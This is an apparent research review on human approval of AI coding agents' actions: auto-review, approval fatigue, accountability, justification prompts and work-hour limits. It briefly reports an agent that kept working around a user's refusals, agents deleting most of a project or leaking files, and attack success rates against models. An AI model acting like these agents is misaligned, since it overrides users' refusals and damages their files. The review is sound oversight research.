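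The test is better evidence about the models than about the automated reviewers. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with permissions bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Auto-review was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds in successful attacks on a more easily misled model. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

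Automated approval is a recent change across the industry. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 production systems used a model to check each action against what the user had asked for. They inferred that companies had learned to rely on people. Auto mode, which was already available as a preview, does roughly this kind of check. Four months later it was a default setting, so the absence they observed was a poor predictor of what companies would do.

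### Practitioners' accounts of their own care

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful over time, but limited attention extended beyond this group. Of all respondents, 20.6% approved requests by default, a third skimmed them, and 47.7% believed they read them carefully.

Some interviewees skipped review because they were in a hurry. Besides the interviewee with three hours to deliver, another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". The study can't show how common this is, because the closest survey question didn't separate haste from fatigue.

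A developer who stops reading requests to view files but still studies deletions is less careful overall, yet may catch just as much harm. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But developers who say they check risky requests may still fail to notice them among dozens of routine ones.

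The answers also depend on the wording of the question. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents said the first but not the second. Some of them may have meant that they think hard in advance about which permissions to grant.

People who approve by reflex may not realize that they do, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that the self-reported figure of 33.6% is an underestimate. They surveyed each person only once, so any reported change over time relies on memory. They also recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. Most importantly, the answers don't show whether respondents approved anything harmful.

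Interviews can still reveal problems that don't show up in logs. One practitioner refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. In a log, these refusals would look like successful reviews. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

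### Public reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues instead started from 290 reports of actual or potential harm, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

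They traced 105 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't reveal what a command would do. Some reports fell into both groups. More reports involved problems with the model (168) or the surrounding software (218), and many had several causes.

Of the 290 reports, 80 (28%) involve auto-approve. This figure cannot be used to estimate the share of coding-agent damage that auto-approve causes, because the reports are not a random sample of accidents and some describe no damage. In the other 210 reports, the harmful action may also have gone ahead without anyone being asked, since several products allow edits inside the project by default.

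The reports also can't show whether auto-approve is riskier than manual approval, because they don't include how many sessions of each kind ended without harm. The similarity between the 28% and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with permissions bypassed doesn't show that the risk is about the same, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while the 25% comes from one product in mid-2026. People who use auto-approve may also be slower to notice damage, or too embarrassed to report it.

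The collection is more useful for showing how failures happen. In one report, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection had worked, but it also blocked a legitimate task. A reviewer who wants to finish the work has a reason to remove such a safeguard even if they aren't tired or habituated.

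Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the user's decisions to the end of the work. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer requests to the user. Users can review what the commands did once instead of repeatedly guessing what each might do, but they still have to read the list of changes before accepting them.

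## Tests of accountability and written justification

A reviewer who expects to explain an approval to someone else has a reason to read the plan more carefully, but may also look for the answer that is easiest to defend. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability". Employers can create it with an interview, a score or a written justification that colleagues will see.

### When having to answer for a decision improves it

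The standard review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how the person reached the decision rather than in a particular result.

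The timing of a request for justification matters because someone who has already decided can only defend the decision. It also matters whether people know their audience's views, since agreeing with a known opinion is less work than thinking. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial political questions. Those who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views toward that person's, while those who knew nothing about the listener considered more sides of the question.

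A developer usually knows what the audience wants. Approval is easier to defend to a manager who is waiting for a feature, while rejection is easier to defend to a security team that will read the log. Either audience could shift the developer's decision threshold without improving their ability to tell good plans from bad ones. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) makes a similar point about the research as a whole, since managers and voters are usually known audiences.

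Professionals seem to adapt what they emphasize to an audience they know. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The paper reports that accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to favor information acceptable to the people they answered to.

Accountability can also make people attend to the wrong things. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by details of little value, more averse to risk, and more committed to projects that were already failing. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He thought the useful kind takes patience to set up, partly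 because people have to respect the audience they answer to.

### Answering for the process or for the result

An employer could hold reviewers accountable for how they check plans or for how often they are right. Most laboratory experiments have found that accountability for process works better, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One explanation is that people held accountable for results are put under more stress but given no guidance on how to achieve good ones.

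Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to workplaces. Participants in the process groups usually didn't know what counted as a good process, so they had to think hard about what a critic might object to. Organizations tend to publish the approved procedure, so employees can meet the standard by following the steps. The experiments may also have treated the groups differently in other ways. Process groups typically expected an interviewer to take an interest in their reasoning, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for correct answers.

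A much longer experiment reached the opposite result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had 1,850 volunteers forecast world events for ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers gave all of them the same training and randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on their process, or equally on both. The table shows the error of each group's averaged forecasts as a Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

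| Judged on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Accuracy | 0.277 |

In a separate comparison, forecasters who were not held accountable had an error of 0.411, compared with 0.282 for those judged on accuracy. This difference is less reliable because the two groups were not well matched and the first group received no feedback.

The result depends partly on how the researchers scored process. Half of the score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated forecasts, how many links they included and how many news stories they opened. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were. Forecasters scored on process wrote reasons that helped other people more than those written by forecasters judged only on accuracy. A company that scored reviewers on minutes spent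 per plan or comments written would be using a similar measure, which reviewers could raise without finding more harmful steps.

Reviewers are harder to score on results than the forecasters were, because the forecasters learned the answer to each question and reviewers often don't learn whether their decisions were right. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, even a complete audit of 200 decisions would typically include only two harmful proposals. An employer could get a usable score by planting more of them, provided that the score also counted false rejections. As a warning about rewarding results, Tetlock and Mellers cite managers at the food company Heinz, who shifted the timing of shipments and payments to produce the yearly earnings growth their bonuses depended on.

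### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested how accountability affects people who work with an automated aid. In a simulated flight, students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes how students behaved without special accountability.

An aid announced most of the events that needed a response. It did not announce six of the 100 events, and students who had the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students without one. On another six events, its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map. The students knew that their instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, yet they followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. They still scored higher overall than students without the aid (89 correct responses out of 100, against 84), because the aid was right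 most of the time.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission (missing problems the automated aid didn't flag) and commission (following its wrong advice). Accountability for response speed or for the tracking task did not help. This suggests that holding reviewers of AI plans accountable mainly for speed gives them no extra reason to look for bad plans.

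The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Their own sense of responsibility may have made them more careful, but it is equally possible that careful pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

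There has been little evidence since then. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors only if they were not held accountable. Wilkins had 40 people share resources with an automated partner in a simple game. Half expected an interview afterward, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, including how much people shared. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports an experiment of the same design and adds that accountable participants took longer to decide. Neither resource-sharing study measured whether people caught a machine's mistakes.

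These sessions were short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. This gap is important for approval fatigue. Even so, RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that holding people accountable for performance or accuracy lowered automation bias, while greater proficiency with AI did not reliably do so.

Research on coding has so far described accountability without measuring its effect on errors. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) reported on interviews with 16 software engineers, followed by focus groups that simulated reviews by colleagues and by a language model. Engineers felt answerable for their code because of their personal standards, pride, integrity and reputation. When a colleague reviewed the code, the engineer and the reviewer shared that responsibility. Review by a language model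 disrupted this because the engineers did not feel accountable to a model. None of the five experiments described earlier, on approving agents' actions and plans, compared reviewers who had to justify their decisions with reviewers who didn't.

### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best evidence on written justification comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to reduce such prescribing for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

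One remedy prompted clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection to write a reason, which would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they gave none, the record would state that no justification was given. They could avoid the note by canceling the order. Another remedy was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing. The third displayed suggestions for other treatments on the screen.

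The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive none, some or all of these remedies. Linder and colleagues (2017) then tracked prescribing for a year after the remedies stopped. They re-estimated the prescribing rates, so their starting figures differ slightly from the trial's final figures.

| Remedy | Start of trial | After 18 months | Start of follow-up | A year after the remedies stopped |
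|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |

Prescribing fell by half even among clinicians who received no intervention, perhaps because every clinician had received training and knew about the study. Written justification reduced it by a further 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The effect of suggested alternatives could have been due to chance.

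The effect of written justification lasted through 18 months of use, much longer than any laboratory session, but the justification group lost most of its advantage within a year after the prompts stopped. Peer comparison kept more of its benefit. Clinicians may have come to see low prescribing as part of being a good doctor, whereas the justification prompt worked mainly because it appeared when they placed an order. A company that adopts written justification should therefore expect to keep requiring it.

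Written justification will probably help less with approving AI plans than it did in the trial. The trial covered only infections for which guidelines advise against antibiotics, so nearly every order that triggered the prompt was a mistake. Clinicians could improve simply by becoming more reluctant to prescribe, without getting better at telling good orders from bad. If only one in 100 of an agent's proposals is harmful, extra reluctance will mostly block useful work, and a reviewer who spends 20 seconds justifying each approval will spend about 33 minutes writing for every harmful proposal.

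Second, clinicians had to write a reason if they wanted to go ahead, but not if they canceled. With permission prompts, as at the patent office, refusing takes more work than approving. Asking for a reason to approve would reverse that pressure, and asking for one with either answer would make the choice more neutral but require more writing.

### Reasons that say nothing

Doctors have long had to give reasons for overriding some drug alerts, but the reasons they give are often of little use. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined more than 290,000 overrides at American veterans' hospitals. Prescribers had to enter a reason for overriding a critical alert, but 53% of the entries amounted to "no reason provided". Reviewers rated only about 20% as useful to the pharmacist who had to check the order.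 The most common clinical explanations were that the patient was already taking both drugs and that somebody was monitoring the patient.

A stock phrase can accurately state a good reason to continue a prescription, such as that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. But the phrase is just as easy to enter without checking, so a supervisor can't tell from it which prescribers checked.

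The antibiotic trial may have had a better result because its prompt was rarer than a typical drug alert, because colleagues might read the note, or because the wording made an empty box look bad. No experiment has separated the effects of these features. For a coding agent, a written reason probably suits the same few severe actions as typing out a server's name does, and the question should be one that a stock phrase such as "looks fine" can't answer. For example, before deleting branches on a shared server, a developer might have to name the branches that other people still use. The developer could still defeat the purpose by asking the agent to write the reason.

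### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can also make a reviewer think without requiring any justification. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 online participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice that was right 75% of the time.

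One design made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, then let them change their answer. Another showed the advice only if they clicked to ask for it. The third made them wait while the AI appeared to be working. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the advice at once with an explanation or a note about the AI's confidence.

With the forcing designs, people accepted wrong advice less often, but still accepted some of it. They gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The benefit went mainly to people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Others may answer the first question carelessly and then accept the AI's advice anyway, in which case the designs would do little for the employees who most need help.

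A person can work out an ingredient swap alone in under a minute. Few reviewers could draft a ten-step plan before reading the agent's, and doing so would remove much of the reason for using an agent. A lighter version would ask the developer, before the plan appears, to write a list of the files and servers the task should touch. Yan's experiment is a reason for caution, because people who set rules for an assistant in advance later approved more of its overreach than people who set none.

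### Friction and practice for users of agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi build on this research in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. Tired reviewers also approve weak plans, and if developers train the next model on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are pleasant to skim.

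Some of their proposals add friction at the moment of decision. A reviewer might record a view before seeing the agent's, answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", or choose between alternatives instead of accepting a single recommendation. Others protect skill over a longer period by having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and by teaching them which kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their attention is fading.

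Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to plant errors and to give a break, different work or retraining to anyone who misses them. They say reviewers should not gain from the approval, and employers should drop targets that reward volume. The last two measures address the known-audience problem, since a reviewer with a delivery target already knows which answer the employer prefers. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance that employers could misuse.

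It lists remedies but tests none of them. Skill practice could plausibly help, but nobody has shown that developers who write code unaided one day a week catch more harmful proposals on the other four days.

The most serious practical objection to requiring written justification is that users will turn review off to avoid the extra work. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, but their answers to critics address other objections. Users already bypass permissions in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. If a justification box raised the catch rate from 15% to 40%, but 70% of users then turned off all review, the overall catch rate would fall to 12%.

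The clinicians in the antibiotic trial had no such switch because their employers controlled the record system. A company can likewise lock its developers' settings, but the developers may then enter stock phrases instead of bypassing the prompts. Limiting the prompts to a few severe actions would give people less reason to do either.

### Responsibility without control

Holding reviewers accountable assumes that they could have done better. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame even if that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both,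 public accounts focused on operators who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

A developer who has four seconds per prompt, or who sees only `cargo build`, is in a similar position. Requiring a signature on each approval would record who was responsible, but it wouldn't give the developer more time or information. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* attributes much of the problem to workplaces where scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. People who can't influence a result also have good reason to focus on protecting themselves, for example by rejecting anything unusual or keeping evidence that they followed the procedure.

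*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting people feel that the computer made the decision. Making a named person answerable may counteract this, provided they have the time to investigate and the authority to refuse.

European law partly meets that condition. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately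 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions address Elish's concern about power better than her concern about impossible tasks. They set no minimum time per decision, no maximum number of decisions and no required catch rate. An employer could train overseers about automation bias and still give them more cases than they can read.

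The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is in neither category, so Article 14 will probably not apply to most developers who approve an agent's plans.

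## Tests of work-hour limits for safety-critical staff

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't limit their working hours. Regulators have long limited the hours of pilots, air traffic controllers, airport screeners and trainee doctors, and researchers have tested some of these limits in randomized trials.

### Why people get sleepy

The two-process model is the standard account of sleepiness. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces it to his experiments on sleep-deprived rats in the 1970s. Process S is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and declines during sleep. Process C is the daily rhythm of the body clock, which continues whether or not the person has slept.

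If *S*₀ is the pressure at the start and 1 is the most it can reach, the pressure after *t* hours is:

awake: *S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₀) × exp(−*t*/18.2)

asleep: *S* = *S*₀ × exp(−*t*/4.2)

The two time constants come from a 1984 version of the model. For someone who regularly sleeps eight hours, sleep pressure rises from 0.09 on waking to 0.62 after 16 hours awake and 0.76 after 24. If that person slept only four hours after a 16-hour day, sleep pressure would fall to 0.24, more than twice the usual level on waking.

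In the two-process model, total sleepiness is the sum of sleep pressure and the body clock's drive for sleep. The body clock promotes sleep most strongly in the early morning, so someone who stays up all night may feel worse at 5 a.m. than at 10 a.m., even though they have been awake for less time. Adding the two processes is a simplification. Borbély notes that the daily rhythm of waking disappears when sleep pressure is high. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of experiments that partly support the model and partly conflict with it.

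Alertness also depends on sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. It usually fades within about half an hour but can last longer. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. by an agent's request to repair a live system would have to judge the request in that state. Even a rested person's performance can decline during long, unbroken work, as in the vigilance decrement.

### Long wakefulness compared with alcohol

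In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol on 40 people. In one session, the participants stayed awake for 28 hours, starting at 8 a.m. In another, they drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. They repeatedly took a computer test of hand-eye coordination during both sessions. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After 24 hours, they performed about as badly as they did at 0.10%.

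Participants reached 17 hours awake at 1 a.m. and 24 hours at 8 a.m., so the experiment can't separate the effects of time awake from those of time of day. Tracking is also a very different task from judging a plan.

*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which doctors' performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived doctor would do worse than about 93% of rested ones. But the review warns against equating test scores or harmless errors with injuries to patients.

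Evidence from actual work is harder to interpret. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes a study that followed more than 4,800 trainee doctors over eight years. Those who worked over 48 hours a week reported more medical errors, and the risk doubled above 60 hours. However, the doctors reported their own errors, and those who worked longer weeks had more time to make them.

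### Limits for pilots and air traffic controllers

Part 117 of the federal aviation rules limits the flight duty period of American airline pilots, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the last aircraft is parked. The limit depends on when the pilot starts and how many flights are scheduled, as these rows from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* show.

| Start of duty | Hours allowed, 1 flight | Hours allowed, 4 flights | Hours allowed, 7 or more flights |
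|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6:00–6:59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00–11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5:00–9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11:00–11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a pilot who lives in Chicago reports there at 6:30 a.m. for four flights. The duty period is limited to 12 hours, so it must end by 6:30 p.m. At most nine of those hours may be flying time. If a storm causes delays, the airline and the captain can extend the day by up to two hours, to 8:30 p.m. The pilot must then have ten hours off, including the chance to sleep for eight, and can't report again before 6:30 the next morning.

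A pilot who had arrived from Tokyo the night before would have a shorter limit of 10.5 hours. The airline would have to use the table row for the time in Tokyo, where it would be evening, and subtract 30 minutes because the pilot had not adjusted to Chicago time. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* also sets longer-term limits, including 100 hours of flying in any 28 days.

The table sets the shortest limits for night starts to allow for the body clock, but it can't ensure that a pilot sleeps beforehand. A pilot who got up at 8 a.m., didn't nap and reported at 11:30 p.m. could legally be scheduled for four flights over nine hours, and would have been awake for more than 24 hours by the end. Part 117 therefore also requires pilots to declare themselves fit for duty.

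Staff shortages have complicated the rest rules for air traffic controllers. Until 2024, a controller could start work as little as eight hours after the previous shift, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024). After an expert panel on fatigue, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the controllers' union agreed to 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 before and after a midnight shift. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the 12-hour requirement before midnight shifts for all of 2026, leaving a minimum of 10 hours, but kept the 12 hours afterward. In *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025), the union's president, Daniels, attributed the change to staffing levels and difficulty meeting the rest requirements. The FAA told FLYING that the change would give managers more flexibility during busy evenings (*FAA Modifies Rest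 Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*).

FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) describes a plan, agreed in 2024, for rest breaks of a minimum length during shifts, in which controllers may nap if staffing allows. The plan includes training on becoming fully alert before returning to work, to guard against sleep inertia. The agency also wants controllers to spend more of each shift directing traffic. A report cited in The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing* estimated that this time could rise from about four hours a shift to more than five. Controllers could therefore have enough time to sleep but still have to concentrate for longer at work.

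### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes at a time checking X-ray images of cabin baggage, followed by at least ten minutes without reviewing images. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested this limit for four months at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners either to the usual 20-minute sessions or to sessions of up to 60 minutes, which screeners could end early if they felt tired. The analysis covers the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. The airport's software inserted images of fake threats into about one bag in 45 and immediately showed screeners whether they had caught each one.

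Screeners caught 85.5% of the fake threats in the long-session group and 85.7% in the usual-length group. Within the long sessions, detection stayed steady at low or average image rates but declined at high ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues discuss found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of missed threats roughly doubled.

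As time passed, screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues think the screeners changed how they responded to save effort, rather than running out of attention. In signal detection terms, the screeners' decision threshold may have risen, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they didn't know which of the rejected bags were harmless.

The trial is weak evidence about a full hour of screening because the long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average and tired screeners could stop. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. Breaks may have other benefits. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that breaks reduced screeners' distress in a simulated task without affecting their performance.

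### Four trials of doctors' hours

American hospitals traditionally gave residents (trainee doctors, called interns in their first year) shifts of 24 hours or more. Four randomized trials compared schedules that allowed such shifts with schedules that restricted them.

A 2004 study by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues covered interns working in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The FIRST trial, which Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, covered 117 surgical training programs. iCOMPARE, whose patient results Jeffrey Silber and colleagues published in 2019, covered 63 internal medicine programs. ROSTERS, which Landrigan's team published in 2020, covered six children's intensive care units.

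| Trial | Main outcome | Longer shifts allowed | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan, 2004 | Serious errors by interns per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| FIRST, 2016 | Death or serious complication | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | Deaths within 30 days, before and during the trial | 12.6%, then 12.5% | 11.7%, then 12.2% |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

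Shorter shifts seemed clearly safer in a 2004 trial. Two large trials between then and 2020 found no sign that longer shifts harmed patients. In the 2020 ROSTERS trial, however, shorter shifts seemed clearly more dangerous. Its statistical model estimated that they increased errors by 53%, more than the raw rates suggest.

The results disagree partly because the schedules changed doctors' sleep by different amounts. Each week, interns on the shorter schedule in 2004 worked about 20 fewer hours and slept 5.8 hours more. In iCOMPARE, interns under the stricter rules slept only about 11 minutes more a day. FIRST and iCOMPARE kept an 80-hour limit on the average working week for both groups, so they tested shift length much more than total hours.

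The trials also measured different things. Landrigan's teams looked for individual errors, many of which a nurse or senior doctor can correct before they do harm. The iCOMPARE analysis looked at deaths, which matter more but are an insensitive measure of one trainee's alertness. It was designed to rule out an increase of one percentage point in the death rate, and it could not rule out an increase of 0.93 points, or 93 additional deaths per 10,000 patients.

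Shorter shifts create more handovers, in which one doctor passes responsibility for a patient to another and may leave out important information. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Residents under the standard rules were also more likely to leave during an operation (13% against 7%). But handovers alone can't easily explain the ROSTERS result, because shorter shifts also required more handovers in 2004, when errors fell.

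Workload is a better explanation. In 2004 four interns covered the work that three had done before. In ROSTERS each resident had 6.7 patients on the long shifts and 8.8 on the short ones. After the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. This doesn't prove that workload caused the extra errors, because nobody assigned the workloads at random. The shorter schedule also had more errors at only three of the hospitals, with about the same number at two and fewer at one.

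Residents in ROSTERS got more rest on the shorter schedule. *Medical shift work* reports that they slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on the longer schedule. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* notes that their attention also failed less often in tests. They still made more errors on the shorter schedule, apparently because each had more patients to look after.

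### Rested reviewers can still stop reading

A limit on working hours would help a developer who approves an agent's plans at 3 a.m. after 20 hours awake. It would do little about habituation, because a reviewer with a pilot's 12-hour limit could still answer a prompt every minute, or 720 a day.

Scrutiny can drop sharply much sooner. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At one prompt a minute, 50 prompts take less than an hour. The two figures come from different testers, so they may exaggerate the decline. The dialog experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues are firmer evidence that repetition can quickly reduce scrutiny. Their participants answered the same dialog for only five minutes, and in the replication, the share who responded to a change fell to about a third when the dialog was repeated more.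 A good night's sleep beforehand would probably not have prevented that drop.

The airport trial shows that such a collapse isn't inevitable. However, its screeners rejected about 11% of bags and regularly learned whether they had caught a fake threat. Claude Code users refuse a much smaller share of prompts and may never learn what they missed. Limiting continuous reviewing may therefore work better when combined with planted tests.

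### Limits on approvals per hour

An employer could cap approvals per hour, schedule breaks or rotate reviewers, but no published trial seems to have measured how many of an agent's errors people catch under any of these measures. Researchers have proposed or modeled such measures for people who check an AI's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose giving a break or different work to reviewers who miss planted errors, and DeCCaF's simulated fraud analysts had daily limits.

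American rules on cervical cancer screening limit work similar to reviewing AI-generated plans, since the reviewer may rely on a machine's selection. A laboratory worker may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, and employers may not use that maximum as a target. A slide counts as half if the worker looks only at the parts a computer selected. But an AI agent's requests vary much more in length and difficulty than slides do, so a cap of 100 approvals a day would count a request to read a file the same as a plan to move a database.

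Breaks could also backfire, as shorter shifts apparently did in ROSTERS. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 requests an hour, or one a minute. If an employer copies the airport rule but sends just as many requests, the reviewer has 40 minutes to answer them, or 40 seconds each. In the drift-diffusion model with a fixed reading time, d′ would fall by about 18%, and the break would have to restore more than that to be worthwhile.

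Rotating reviewers adds handovers. A reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's task may not know what the user asked for or which file came from confidential data, and Hossain and colleagues found that people catch fewer violations without such information. Changing reviewers between tasks would be safer, as would giving the new reviewer the original request and a record of the agent's earlier actions.

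A useful trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without breaks and plant harmful requests throughout. It would need to add staff to keep the reading time per request the same in both groups, then repeat the comparison without the extra staff, because many employers would introduce breaks without hiring.
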